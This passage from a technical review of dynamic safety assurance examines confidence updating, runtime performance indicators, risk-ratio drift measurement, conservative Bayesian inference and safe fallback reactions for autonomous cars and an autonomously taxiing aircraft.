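The belief of 0.956 estimates recall, not the probability that a claim about recall is true. That probability depends on the minimum recall claimed. The same counts give a probability of about 93% that the detector finds at least 95% of cones, but only about 18% that it finds at least 96%.

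These figures also assume that the test cones resemble the cones on the road. The paper therefore adds uncertainty to the opinion to allow for doubts about the dataset's quality. How much to add is a matter of judgement. If engineers raised the uncertainty to 0.1, the test of 2,440 cones would carry only as much weight as a test of 18 cones.

### Adding evidence and penalising violations

While the simulated car drives, software updates the opinion through a safety performance indicator (SPI):

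1. In each camera frame, the software counts the nearby cones and the ones the detector missed.
2. If the detector missed at least half of them, the frame is a violation. Otherwise it is a success.
3. After 10 frames, the software turns the successes and violations into a new opinion.
4. It adds this evidence to the earlier opinion, which amounts to adding up the counts.
5. It applies an extra penalty for any violations.

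In the paper's notation, with ω for the opinion about the claim and ω_SPI for the opinion from the 10 frames, the updated opinion is

ω′ = ¬ω_SPI ⊠ (ω ⊕ ω_SPI)

where ⊕ adds the evidence, ¬ swaps belief and disbelief, and ⊠ applies the penalty.

Without the penalty, belief in the claim would fall only from 0.956 to (2,334 + 5) ÷ (2,442 + 10) = 0.954 if the detector missed at least half of the cones in 5 of 10 frames. A car that repeatedly loses sight of half a barrier is in immediate danger, so a drop of 0.002 is useless as a warning. In the paper's approach, confidence should grow slowly while nothing goes wrong and drop at once after a violation.

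The penalty comes from work on defeaters. In *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2025) formalise defeaters so that engineers can include them when calculating confidence. The operator used for the cones moves belief to disbelief in proportion to the belief that a violation occurred and leaves uncertainty unchanged.

The simplest version of such a penalty reduces belief in the claim by a fraction equal to the belief in a violation. Five violations in 10 frames give a belief in a violation of 5 ÷ 12, or 0.42, so belief in the claim would fall from 0.954 to 0.56. Even one violation would lower it to 0.88. The detector would then need about 3,600 frames without a violation, or three minutes at 20 frames a second, to bring belief back to 0.95.

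The simulation showed the same pattern. In a scene where the detector missed several cones, probably because they hid one another, belief dropped, then recovered slowly. By the end, belief and uncertainty were both lower than at the start. In a short night-time scene, more uncertainty remained because the car had gathered little evidence.

The paper describes the rule as deliberately non-Bayesian, since Bayesian updating here would only add the counts. A simpler way to make the claim responsive is to set the initial uncertainty to 0.1. Plain counting then lowers belief from 0.86 to 0.74 after the same five violations. This drop is smaller than the one from the penalty but easier to explain, because it results from the engineers' decision to count the test as equivalent to 18 cones.

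Moving belief to disbelief is also questionable when test and road results conflict. A detector that missed 4% of cones in testing but half on the road may be facing conditions that the test did not cover. This is a reason to be less certain about how well the detector works in general, yet the final opinion looks more certain than the first. The 2025 work also defines a "skeptical" challenger, which may suit such cases better.

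### Three cases that mislead the rule

Some simple cases show how far the calculated belief can differ from the detector's performance. The third row of the table uses the simplest version of the penalty and assumes that misses are independent.

| What the car encounters | Share of cones found | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 frames with five cones each, of which the detector misses two | 60% | 0.956 | 0.969 |
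| An hour of road without any cones | No cones to find | 0.956 | 0.999 |
| 100 frames with two cones each, and misses as rare as in the test | 95.7% | 0.956 | About 0.47 on average |

In the first case, the detector misses 40% of the cones in every frame. This is below the 50% threshold, so the software records 1,000 successes, and belief in a claim based on 95.7% recall rises. If the software counted cones instead of frames, belief would fall to 0.90 after the first 100 frames, because the detector would have missed 200 cones when the test predicted about 22.

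The second result occurs because the monitor gives a frame without cones a miss ratio of zero, which counts as a success. At 20 frames a second, an hour on an empty road adds 72,000 successes, about 30 times as many observations as in the original test. Belief rises to 0.999 even though the detector had no cones to find.

In the third case, the monitor flags about 8% of frames by chance, so 59% of the 10-frame windows contain at least one violation, and the penalties accumulate quickly. With six cones in view, the detector would have to miss three at once, which would happen in only about one frame in 700. The calculated belief therefore depends heavily on how many cones are nearby.

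All three problems arise because the software adds frames to a count of cones. A frame with ten cones counts as one observation, the same as a single cone in the test. Engineers could avoid this by updating the claim with cone totals and using the violations only to slow the car down. The paper suggests a similar approach for future work, using separate claims for fast warning indicators and slow outcome data so that the software does not count the same evidence twice.

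How much an uneventful period should add to confidence depends on how defeaters are interpreted. Diemert (2026) distinguishes three interpretations in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*. Under the eliminative interpretation, rejecting a defeater increases belief in the claim, and belief can reach its maximum without any positive support. Under the deductive interpretation, rejecting a defeater only restores the belief it could have taken away. Under the strict interpretation, one unresolved defeater defeats the claim completely, much as UL 4600 treats a violated SPI.

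The eliminative interpretation is dangerous because an hour without violations adds belief even if, as on the empty road, nothing tested the detector. But the deductive interpretation would ignore useful evidence, such as an hour in which the detector found 5,000 cones. It makes more sense to count only the occasions on which the detector could have failed.

Even those occasions are not independent, although the method assumes that its windows are. At 20 frames a second, a 10-frame window lasts half a second, and the next window shows mostly the same cones. Ten seconds beside one barrier would add 200 successes, although the car encountered only one group of cones. The paper leaves this correlation to future work.

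The updates also relied on the simulator's ground truth. On real roads, people would have to label the recordings first. The paper reports how belief changed in several scenes, but does not compare the final beliefs with the detector's actual recall in those scenes.

### One opinion for each situation

A single opinion about a detector also hides how its performance varies between conditions. In August 2026, some of the same researchers proposed *CUBICS*, a method that divides the operational design domain into situations, such as rain at night, and keeps a separate opinion for each. It assumes the component's failure rate is roughly constant within a situation. It combines the opinions into an overall one, weighting each by how often its situation occurs.

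The researchers first simulated a component with a known failure rate in each of eight situations. Over 5,000 cycles, the opinions converged on the true rates, though those for rarer situations remained more uncertain. Because the simulation was designed to satisfy the method's assumptions, this result confirms only that the method works when those assumptions hold.

They then tested an object detector on road images from the BDD100K dataset. For people, the results included:

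| Situation | Found | Missed | Uncertainty | Expected recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.0001 | 0.653 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.0005 | 0.650 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.0053 | 0.581 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.0833 | 0.250 |

The 22 people in fog are less than 0.1% of the total. If the detector had missed all of them, the pooled recall would still have been 0.653.

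Recall in the foggy case appears inadequate, although *CUBICS* uses it as an example of recall that appears adequate but needs more data. More data would help, but the Beta distribution for 5 successes and 17 failures gives a 95% probability that recall is between 10% and 44%, and even 44% is far below the pooled figure. The true range is probably wider, because several of the 22 people may have appeared in the same few images. An operator would still have good reason to keep the cars out of fog at dawn and dusk until engineers had tested further.

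When the researchers combined the separate opinions, expected recall for people was again 0.653, but the uncertainty was 21 times the pooled value. For bikes, cars and trucks, it was 15 to 25 times the pooled value. The higher uncertainty for people is equivalent to having about 1,150 observations instead of 24,650, and it widens the 95% range from about ±0.6 percentage points to about ±2.8.

*CUBICS* presents the pooled result as potentially overconfident. The pooled range is correct if the images are a random sample of the conditions in which the cars will drive, because the sample then has the right mixture of situations. It is misleading for any single situation, or for cars that will drive in a different mixture. If a tenth of all people appeared in fog at dawn or dusk, recall would fall to about 0.61, which is outside even the wider range. The separate opinions are therefore more useful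 than the extra uncertainty in the combined one.

### Priors and misclassified conditions

The base rate matters only where data are scarce. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.9 raises expected recall from 0.6499 to 0.6503 on clear days, but from 0.217 to 0.283 in fog at dawn or dusk. The test images contained only one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. Expected recall for that case is 0.33 with a base rate of 0.5. It would be 0.60 with a base rate of 0.9, and that estimate would come almost entirely from the assumed base rate.

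Ranking situations by expected recall alone would mislead an operator. The single missed truck gets 0.33, a better score than people in fog at dawn or dusk, and an untested situation would get 0.5. Ranking by the lower end of the 95% range avoids this problem, because that end stays low until there is enough good evidence.

A car may also be unsure which situation it is in. *CUBICS* then splits each observation. If the software gives an 80% probability to fog and 20% to clear air, a miss counts as 0.8 of a miss in fog and 0.2 of a miss in clear air. This seems fair, but it ignores what the miss itself says about the weather. Suppose the detector misses half of all people in fog and 5% in clear air. The probability that the miss happened in fog is then

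(0.8 × 0.5) ÷ (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05) ≈ 0.98

Splitting by the original 80% moves the estimates for the two situations closer together. If all the evidence about fog came from such moments, the estimated miss rate in fog would approach 41% instead of 50%.

Outright misclassification has a stronger effect. The researchers moved up to half of the evidence from clear days into other situations, which made the estimates for those situations too optimistic, particularly where data were scarce. They conclude that such errors mainly reduce the benefit of separate opinions and do not make the results falsely precise. Their formulas indicate that this may not hold for the foggy case. If software wrongly labelled 1% of the clear-day evidence as fog at dawn or dusk, about 42 cases would join the original 22. Expected recall would rise from 0.25 to 0.51 and uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.030,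 so the opinion would become wrong and more certain.

Finer divisions leave many situations with almost no data, since ten conditions that are each present or absent already produce 1,024 situations, but coarser divisions hide differences such as dark clothing at night. *CUBICS* also gives old evidence the same weight as new, so it may react slowly when a detector gets worse. It counts missing a distant, half-hidden person the same as missing someone just ahead, and it assigns no opinion to conditions that nobody listed.

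### Confidence in a whole argument

Engineers can extend these calculations from single claims to a complete safety argument. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (Herd, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) also assigns opinions to the links of a GSN diagram, to express how well a lower claim or item of evidence supports the claim above it. These opinions quantify the doubts that engineers would otherwise discuss at an assurance claim point.

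In their small example, every link has a belief of 0.95. Even if the engineers are completely certain of all three items of evidence, belief in the top claim is only 0.86. With beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 in the evidence, the top claim has a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21.

The 0.95 is illustrative, and the result depends on how many links the argument has. Even if the evidence were certain, a chain of ten such links would reduce belief to roughly 0.6. Engineers who explained their reasoning in more steps would get a lower score than those who skipped steps, unless they assigned a higher belief to each smaller step.

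Herd and colleagues argue that the calculation helps engineers find weak links, explore the effect of new evidence, and reassess confidence after every change. It also lets evidence raise or lower confidence in a claim by degrees. In a purely qualitative argument, an SPI violation either refutes a claim or leaves it unchanged, and good performance in operation cannot directly strengthen the claim. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that their operators for combining claims assume that the pieces of evidence are independent, although several metrics often come from the same dataset or model.

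Assigning numbers to confidence in a safety argument can be useful in itself, because people have to examine each step. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied a quantitative method to an argument that an AI model could not help with cyberattacks. It found that the numbers were difficult to produce, but that trying to produce them could improve the safety case.

### What prior confidence can add

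The argument for quantifying confidence is strongest for systems that almost never fail. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, point out that showing a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour by testing alone would take about a billion hours, or more than a century even with 1,000 copies of the system running at once. Aircraft makers can justify claiming such low rates only because they have good reasons, before testing, to believe that the system contains few or no critical faults.

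Suppose engineers are 95% confident that a system has no critical faults, and that any faults would make it fail at a rate of λ per hour. After *t* hours without a failure, the expected failure rate is

0.05 × λe^(−λt) ÷ (0.95 + 0.05 × e^(−λt))

λe^(−λt) is never more than 1 ÷ (e × t), so the expected rate is at most about 0.02 ÷ t for any value of λ. Ten million hours without a failure, a hundredth of the billion hours, would bring it down to 2 × 10⁻⁹ per hour or less.

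Most of that improvement comes from the initial 95% confidence, which is a judgement about the design and development process. If the engineers were only 50% confident, the limit would be 19 times as high. The argument also doesn't work for the cone detector, because nobody can believe it is free of faults after it missed 106 cones in testing. The argument might work for a simple emergency-braking controller that engineers have verified mathematically.

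### The case for words

Critics of quantified confidence mostly worry about how people will read the result. Diemert explains that a confidence of 0.96 in a safety claim does not mean the system will fail 4 times in 100, and admits making this mistake when first encountering such methods. More decimal places can make a figure look more credible, even when it started as an expert's rough judgement. There is also no established way to decide whether a rise from 0.87 to 0.89 is meaningful, or which value is high enough for release.

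For the cone detector, the belief of 0.956 is an estimate of recall, which is a frequency, whereas an expert's belief of 0.9 that the dataset is complete is a degree of conviction. Their product, 0.86, is neither the share of cones the detector will find nor the probability that its recall is good enough. Before combining the two, engineers would have to replace the recall with the probability that it meets a stated limit.

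Gohar and colleagues warn that people can manipulate confidence figures to make a case look rigorous. The 19 practitioners Diemert interviewed found quantitative methods laborious, subjective and hard to understand, and preferred peer review, checklists and a deliberate search for defeaters. Diemert also cites a review by Graydon and Holloway, who found that nobody had shown empirically that any published method for assessing confidence gives trustworthy results.

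A numerical confidence in a claim doesn't show how well informed the person who chose it was. *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic* (Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues, 2025) therefore classifies each claim as true, false or uncertain. Engineers may call a claim true or false only if the evidence points consistently in one direction, its interpretation is uncontroversial, its source is trustworthy, and the method behind it is sound. If the justification for a step in the argument is uncertain or false, the conclusion of that step is uncertain, however good the evidence supporting it.

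In one example, software finds as many cracks in a set of photographs as human experts do. Experts might find more cracks on site than in photographs, so this result does not establish that the software matches an expert's physical inspection. The top claim stays uncertain until someone investigates this gap. A confidence calculation might have produced a respectable figure such as 0.8 and made the gap easier to overlook.

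The drawback is that one doubt anywhere can make the whole case uncertain. Hafver and colleagues accept this because they think engineers should not accept an argument with remaining uncertainties. Some uncertainty always remains for a car on public roads, but the method lets engineers treat a doubtful claim as an assumption if they can enforce it, or can reliably detect when it becomes false and respond. Under this approach, a good runtime monitor can justify relying on an assumption that nobody could prove before release. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real cases.

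Diemert proposes that experts state their belief in a safety claim in phrases such as "very high belief", which software then combines by fixed rules. The beliefs can also depend on live indicators. Using phrases instead of numbers avoids false precision, but someone still has to decide whether "high belief" is enough for the cars to keep driving.

A more practical compromise is to state the probability in the claim itself. According to Hafver and colleagues, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this and use statistical analysis as evidence for the claim. Engineers then judge qualitatively whether the argument is sound and whether any doubts remain. This suits field data because it applies statistics only to what can be counted and does not require engineers to put a number on the quality of an inference.

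Engineers could claim that the cone detector finds at least 95% of nearby cones within its operational design domain, and require 95% confidence in that claim. The original test gives about 93% confidence, so they would need roughly 600 more cones at the same success rate. They would also have to argue that the test cones resemble those at real roadworks, and monitor whether that remains true.

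## Measuring how operational risk has changed

An operator cannot tell from lower confidence in a claim how much more dangerous the system has become. If a camera-based detector starts to miss 15% of traffic cones instead of 5%, the danger may hardly change in a car whose lidar also detects cones, but it may triple in a car that relies on the camera alone. The penalty in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* would lower belief in the claim equally in both cars.

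Denney and Pai link field measurements to a model that calculates the probability of an accident. They revise that probability between missions and over the life of a fleet, whereas Asaadi and colleagues estimate an aircraft's position during a single taxi run.

### A bow-tie model of taxiing

Denney and Pai's example is the aircraft that follows a runway centreline with a camera and a neural network. They model it with a bow-tie diagram, the type of diagram that ReSonAte uses for collisions. This one covers slow taxiing at dusk, in poor visibility, on a wet runway without crosswind:

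- **Threats:** the controller malfunctions and steers the aircraft away from the centreline, or the centreline markings are not visible. Each has an estimated probability of 5%.
- **Prevention barriers:** runtime monitoring, a backup controller, redundancy, and perception failover, which disengages the neural network when the aircraft strays too far.
- **Hazard:** the aircraft exceeds its permitted distance from the centreline.
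- **Recovery barrier:** emergency braking.
- **Consequence:** the aircraft runs off the side of the runway.

A barrier's integrity is the probability that it works in the stated conditions. If barriers fail independently, the risk from each threat is the threat's probability multiplied by the probability that every barrier in its path fails, as in ReSonAte. The total risk is approximately the sum of the risks from all threats.

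To connect this model to field data, Denney and Pai define a safety measurement basis. It contains measures (directly observable quantities), metrics calculated from those measures, and indicators. An indicator combines a metric with a threshold and an exposure, which is the amount of operation over which to count. Links connect each indicator to the events, barriers, claims or assumptions it concerns. Denney and Pai want the basis to include every measurable quantity in the argument, and the argument to include the reason each indicator matters. Their software, AdvoCATE, shows each indicator in green or red beside the parts of the safety case it tests.

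The indicator for perception failover allows at most 2 failures in 10 taxi operations. Denney and Pai derived this limit from 32 flight tests, of which 24 succeeded (an integrity of 0.75), and added one standard deviation as a margin. With so few operations, the indicator is unreliable. A barrier whose integrity is still 0.75 has a 47% chance of failing more than twice in 10 operations.

### Practical drift in the example

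Denney and Pai use the model to measure practical drift, in which operators loosen one safeguard after another while nothing goes wrong. They compare it to driving with the flow of traffic above the speed limit, which is not always unsafe but carries more risk. They distinguish it from drift in the operating environment, such as worse weather.

The calculation starts from an approved baseline of 1.60 overruns per 100,000 taxi operations in these conditions. Operators then loosen perception failover, so that the neural network stays in control for longer. Over the next 10 operations, perception failover fails 4 times by its original definition. Adding these results to the tests gives a new integrity of

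(24 + 6) ÷ (32 + 10) ≈ 0.714

This is the mean of an updated Beta distribution. Denney and Pai also infer that the markings were not visible on four occasions. This raises the estimated probability of that threat from 10/200 to 14/210, or 6.7%. With both changes, the model gives 2.39 overruns per 100,000 operations.

Operators later delay emergency braking as well, and its integrity falls to about 0.96. The estimate rises to about 24 per 100,000, although no aircraft has left the runway.

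The risk ratio is the current estimate divided by the approved baseline.

| Stage | Overruns per 100,000 operations | Risk ratio | Risk category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved baseline | 1.60 | 1 | Low |
| Perception failover loosened | 2.39 | 1.49 | Low |
| Emergency braking loosened too | About 24 | About 15 | Medium |

The risk category comes from a matrix with five levels of probability and five of severity. Each probability level covers a range, so the risk can rise by half without changing category. The ratio shows that rise, and a trend line through successive ratios would show how fast the risk is growing.

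Denney and Pai give the last ratio as about 10, measured from the second stage. The ratio to the baseline is 15. An operator who compared each estimate only with the previous one, rather than with the baseline, could accept ten increases of 20% and end up with about six times the original risk.

The two barriers also show why the amount a claim has weakened is a poor measure of danger. The tenfold increase implies that emergency braking started with an integrity of about 0.996, so both barriers lost about 3.6 percentage points of integrity. This raised the chance of failure from 25% to 28.6% for perception failover, a factor of 1.14, but from 0.4% to 4% for emergency braking.

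Waiting for accidents would reveal little of this increase in risk. Even at 24 overruns per 100,000 operations, the chance of completing 1,000 operations without an overrun is 79%, compared with 98% at the baseline.

### Do the numbers fit together?

The update includes ten uses of perception failover, six successful and four failed. But it includes only four occasions when the markings were not visible, which is the threat that triggers this barrier in the example. If there were only four such occasions, the barrier failed every time, and its integrity is 24/36, or 0.67. If there were ten, the probability of the threat rises to 20/210, or 9.5%.

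If the risks from the two threats can be added together, the published results imply that invisible markings account for about 94% of the baseline risk. The risk ratio would then be about 1.7 with four occasions and 2.1 with ten, instead of 1.49. Other events might also trigger the barrier, but the model would then have to include them.

Most of the first increase comes from the estimated frequency of invisible markings, which rose by 33%, while the loosened barrier's failure probability rose by 14%. Under Denney and Pai's distinction, the larger part is environmental drift, so restoring the old failover rule would not remove it.

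If the true rate of invisible markings were 5%, the probability of encountering them in four or more of ten operations would be about 1 in 1,000. The estimate rises only to 6.7% because the earlier data count as 200 operations. An operator should still investigate such an unlikely result, since it suggests that the earlier data no longer describe the runway.

The baseline also conflicts with the example's target level of safety, which is one overrun per million taxi operations across all conditions. Denney and Pai suppose that a tenth of operations take place in the example's conditions, so they allow one overrun per 100,000 of those. They assume that the baseline meets the target, but at 1.60 per 100,000 it is 60% above this limit. The limit is itself generous, because it assumes no overruns in the other nine-tenths of operations. The figures are only illustrative, but they show that a risk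 ratio of 1 means the risk is no higher than the approved baseline, which is not necessarily safe enough.

Finally, the software carries forward only the average of each distribution. If the two updated quantities are independent and everything else in the model is exact, the 95% range for the second estimate runs from about 1.1 to 4.3 overruns per 100,000, which includes the baseline. Even if the barrier had not changed, four or more failures in ten would occur 22% of the time, so the ratio of 1.49 is weak evidence that risk has increased. Denney and Pai plan to carry the full uncertainty through the model.

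### Rare events and small samples

A wider objection is that 42 trials of one barrier cannot support a probability of about 1 in 100,000. The model gets such a small number by multiplying larger ones, and each multiplication relies on an assumption about how the barriers fail. Strigini (2021) argues in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs* that such detailed models are useful for improving a design but less trustworthy for prediction, because they require accurate knowledge of too many things, including how often safeguards fail together.

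Denney and Pai acknowledge the concern and offer the risk ratio as a partial answer. A ratio cancels some errors. If emergency braking were ten times as likely to fail as engineers thought, the baseline and the second estimate would both be ten times too low, and their ratio would still be 1.49.

But a missing threat still distorts a ratio. If an unlisted threat caused another 5 overruns per 100,000 operations throughout, the true ratio would be (2.39 + 5) ÷ (1.60 + 5), or 1.12. A ratio is also only as reliable as the data behind the quantity that changed. The fifteenfold increase depends mainly on the integrity of emergency braking, and it would take about 750 tests without a failure to show with 95% confidence that this integrity was at least 0.996.

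### Conservative Bayesian inference

Engineers can also use conservative Bayesian inference, which relies only on the prior beliefs they can defend. Bayesian inference normally requires a complete prior distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) points out that with few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the shape of this prior. In the conservative method, engineers state only part of the prior. From the complete priors consistent with that part, the method picks the one that gives the least confidence in the system.

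Suppose engineers are confident to degree *a* that the probability of failure per operation is at most ε, and want to show that it is at most a larger limit *b*. After *n* operations without a failure, they can claim a confidence of at least

a(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [a(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − a)(1 − b)ⁿ]

In this worst case, a good system only just meets ε and a bad one is only just worse than *b*, which makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart.

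For the aircraft, suppose *b* is one overrun per 100,000 operations and ε is far smaller. Engineers with 90% prior confidence would need about 75,000 operations without an overrun to reach 95% confidence, which would take about two years if 100 aircraft each taxied once a day in these conditions. Engineers with 10% prior confidence would need about 514,000 operations, and the usual calculation without a prior requires about 300,000.

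As in Bloomfield and Rushby's argument about aircraft, prior confidence reduces the amount of operational testing needed. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) described it as still an open question how to combine the evidence behind that confidence with operational testing in a statistically principled way.

Strigini also proposes estimating something easier, the probability that the next period will pass without an accident. Suppose engineers are 90% confident that overruns practically never happen, and 1,000 operations have passed without one. The chance of another 1,000 without an overrun is then at least 97%, whatever the true rate is if the engineers are wrong. For the next 5,000, it is at least about 94%. An operator can use this result to expand a fleet in steps, with each safe period justifying a larger fleet.

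Both calculations assume that the system and its surroundings stay the same. Loosening emergency braking breaks that assumption, just as a software update does.

### When a failure occurs

A single failure can greatly change the result of conservative inference. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a monitor that either allows or blocks a car's planned manoeuvres. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. In the paper's example, it makes about 9 × 10¹¹ correct decisions, enough for 95% confidence in a certain limit, and then fails once.

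The monitor must make roughly 10¹⁰ further correct decisions to restore that confidence if the log records only that a failure occurred, and about 10¹³ if the log also identifies the type of failure. The less detailed record therefore gives the more optimistic result, even though both calculations assume the worst case.

If an assessor knows that the failure was a missed danger, they can imagine a good monitor that almost never misses a danger but raises false alarms as often as its target permits. The miss is then strong evidence that the monitor is bad, while the long run of correct decisions is only modest evidence that it is good. An assessor who sees only a total count cannot separate the two rates this way. If the assessor's evidence does not rule out a good monitor that *never* misses a danger, one miss reduces the guaranteed confidence to zero, and no number of later successes restores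 it.

When the failure types are unknown, Salako and Muhammad recommend calculating the confidence for every possible combination and using the lowest. They also find that if there is any doubt about whether the monitor's decisions are independent, the guaranteed confidence first rises as failure-free decisions accumulate, then falls towards zero. A monitor that fails too often overall can still have a very long run of successes if easy conditions persist.

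Popov (2026) calls the method "brittle" in *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles*. In one comparison, two accidents in 500 miles made its predictions too pessimistic to be of much practical use. With no accidents, its predictions were slightly more optimistic than those of a model that treated each operating condition separately, so they were not always conservative.

Salako and Muhammad reply that the guarantee applies only to assessments that use the same data and the same statistical model. If the conservative method had also separated the operating conditions, its result would have been the more cautious one. Their reply answers the charge that the mathematics is wrong, but not the complaint about brittleness. It also means an operator cannot treat a result as a worst case merely because the method is called conservative.

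### More risk without any failure

Popov's alternative estimates the accident rate in each operating condition and how often the car meets that condition. In an example with artificially high accident rates, a car drives 100 miles without an accident, but 75 of those miles are in two conditions that engineers expected to make up only a fifth of its driving. The estimated accident rate falls slightly in every condition, but the overall estimate rises from about 2.3 to 3.0 accidents per 1,000 miles because the car spends more time in the most dangerous condition. A model with a single accident rate would miss this increase because it doesn't account for the conditions in which the 100 miles were driven.

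*CUBICS* could detect a similar rise in a pedestrian detector's miss rate. Unlike a bow-tie model, it cannot calculate the effect on collisions, because it does not yet combine several components.

Signs of drift can also come from the way an organisation works. In *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, Krasnovsky (2026) considers software operations in which many useful signals are shares of a total, such as how a team divides its effort. Shares add up to 1, so a larger share for maintenance means a smaller share for something else. Ordinary anomaly detection can mistake such a harmless trade-off for growing risk. Krasnovsky proposes tracking drift with methods suited to shares, and notes that frequent software changes can make a learned model outdated before it encounters a rare failure.

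## From an alarm to a safe reaction and a revised safety case

A warning that risk has risen protects people only if it leads to action. Some actions must happen within seconds, before anyone could read a message. Others take an operator days, and changing the system and its safety case can take months.

### Seconds: slow down, stop or ask for help

A system that cannot safely continue its task needs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, which brings it into a stable condition with as little risk as the situation allows. A car may pull onto the hard shoulder, stop in its lane or drive slowly to the next exit, and a drone may land.

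Stopping immediately can itself be dangerous. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives the examples of a robot that is balancing, bearing a load or physically interacting with something. A two-legged robot that freezes mid-step falls over, and a car that stops in a freeway lane risks being hit from behind.

The nuclear inspection robot in Abeywickrama and colleagues' example has a similar problem. It measures radiation on patrol, slows down above one threshold and halts above a higher one until someone retrieves it. Once it has slowed or halted, it ignores the operator's commands, which prevents unsafe overrides. But it also means the operator cannot steer a halted robot out of the high radiation. One passage of the paper describes the reaction to critical radiation as immediate withdrawal, whereas in the formal model the robot stands still. A safety case would have to state which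 reaction the engineers verified.

The halt also lasts for the rest of the mission. If one reading in 10,000 were falsely critical and the robot took a reading every second, about 16% of half-hour patrols would end in a needless halt.

The best reaction depends on how often alarms are right. Suppose a car on a freeway has a 10% chance of crashing if it ignores a real danger, and a 1% chance of being hit from behind if it stops in its lane. If one alarm in six is real, as with the novelty detector that pooled evidence over time, driving on has a 1.7% risk of a crash, so stopping is safer. If only one alarm in 5,000 is real, as when the detector evaluated each frame separately, the risk of driving on is 0.002%, and stopping is 500 times as dangerous. Slowing down is often a better response to weak evidence, because it has little downside and gives the car more time.

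How much time a car has depends on its speed. If a hazard becomes visible at a distance *d*, the car travels at speed *v* and its brakes slow it at a rate *a*, the time left before it must start to brake is

t = d ÷ v − v ÷ (2a)

The monitor, the planning software and the brakes' own delay all have to fit within *t*. For a hazard that becomes visible at 40 m, the formula gives:

| Speed | Dry road (a = 6 m/s²) | Slippery road (a = 3 m/s²) |
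|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 4.1 s | 3.4 s |
| 50 km/h | 1.7 s | 0.6 s |
| 70 km/h | 0.4 s | None |

The novelty detector that pooled evidence could take about 23 frames to raise an alarm, or 1.15 seconds at 20 frames a second. That is fast enough at 50 km/h on a dry road, where it leaves about half a second for everything else, but too slow at 70 km/h, or at 50 km/h on a slippery road. If engineers cannot make a monitor faster, they can lower the car's speed limit in those conditions or use the monitor only for dangers that develop gradually, such as worsening rain.

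Designers can also set two thresholds for the same monitor. The car could slow from 50 to 30 km/h when the running score reaches 100 and stop when it reaches 10,000. Many of the alarms at the lower threshold would be false, but each would delay the passengers by only a few seconds.

Handing over to a person takes longer. If a remote assistant needs five seconds to understand the scene, a car at 50 km/h travels about 70 m in that time, so the car must first reach a place where it can wait and then ask for help. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* adds that human intervention offers limited protection when operators lack time, information or authority.

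### Days: assess, rebut or restrict

The safety argument still needs repair after a car's immediate reaction. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy want an organisation to be explicitly responsible for collecting the monitoring results and carrying out an impact assessment whenever a monitor reaches its trigger. For privately owned cars, the information may be scattered among owners, independent garages and the manufacturer, possibly in several countries. A robotaxi company has an easier task because it usually controls the whole fleet.

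The assessors start with every branch of the safety argument that refers to the trigger. If the fleet misses over 10% more pedestrians than the tests predicted, they have to consider whether the tests were wrong, the streets have changed, a subsystem performs worse than expected, or the trigger was badly chosen.

They also have to find out whether the problem affects the whole fleet or only part of it, such as the cars in one region. An alarm about a drifting camera casts doubt on every claim about a subsystem that uses the camera's images.

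The operator then either rebuts the challenge or acts on it. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy propose recording each rebuttal in the safety argument next to the challenge it answers. They accept, for example, that the risk may still be tolerable if there have been no significant incidents or another subsystem compensates for the shortfall, and that an isolated alarm in unusual conditions may be unlikely to recur.

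The absence of incidents is weak support for a rebuttal made within days. A fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive 300 km a day covers 2.1 million km a week. Even if it collided twice as often as the British average of once per 3.85 million km, it would have a 34% chance of completing a week without a collision. Judging that a condition is unlikely to recur is also risky for a fleet this large, which would meet a once-in-10-million-km condition about every 33 days. Evidence that another sensor compensates is more useful, because engineers can take the pedestrians the camera missed and count how many the lidar detected.

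Without a good rebuttal, the operator has to restrict the system or ground the fleet. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy would update the safety case for this interim period too, stating the limits in its top-level claim. For example, the claim that the cars are acceptably safe in their operational design domain might then cover only daylight driving.

Such a limit works best when engineers know where the failures occur. The pedestrian detector from the earlier examples misses 0.2% of pedestrians by day and 5% at dusk, and one in six of all pedestrians is encountered at dusk. Keeping the cars off the road at dusk would avoid about 83% of the misses, while the cars would still encounter five-sixths of the pedestrians. If nobody knows the cause, the operator may have to slow every car or take every car off the road.

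Waymo used targeted limits in two 2026 recalls overseen by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. In the first, its cars might slow and then enter standing water on faster roads, so the company tightened its weather limits and changed its maps while it developed a remedy, according to NHTSA (2026). In the second, a fault let cars enter closed freeway construction zones, and NHTSA reports that Waymo similarly restricted freeway driving. The later incursions near Burlingame showed that such limits also need monitoring.

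### Weeks and months: revising the argument

Restrictions give engineers time to repair the system and the safety case. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose a way to do this in which the safety argument itself records which claims are open and what it would take to close them:

1. Before release, engineers mark the claims whose evidence depends on operation. Each mark can hold the condition to monitor, an identifier for the monitor and an estimate of what new evidence would cost.
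2. If a monitor detects a violated assumption, the claim gets the mark "Reopened" and a link to the log. If confidence in a claim falls below its limit, the claim goes back for review with the mark "DeferredEvidence".
3. After a system change or persistent alerts, engineers collect the altered models, monitor logs, incident reports and reopened claims in one package.
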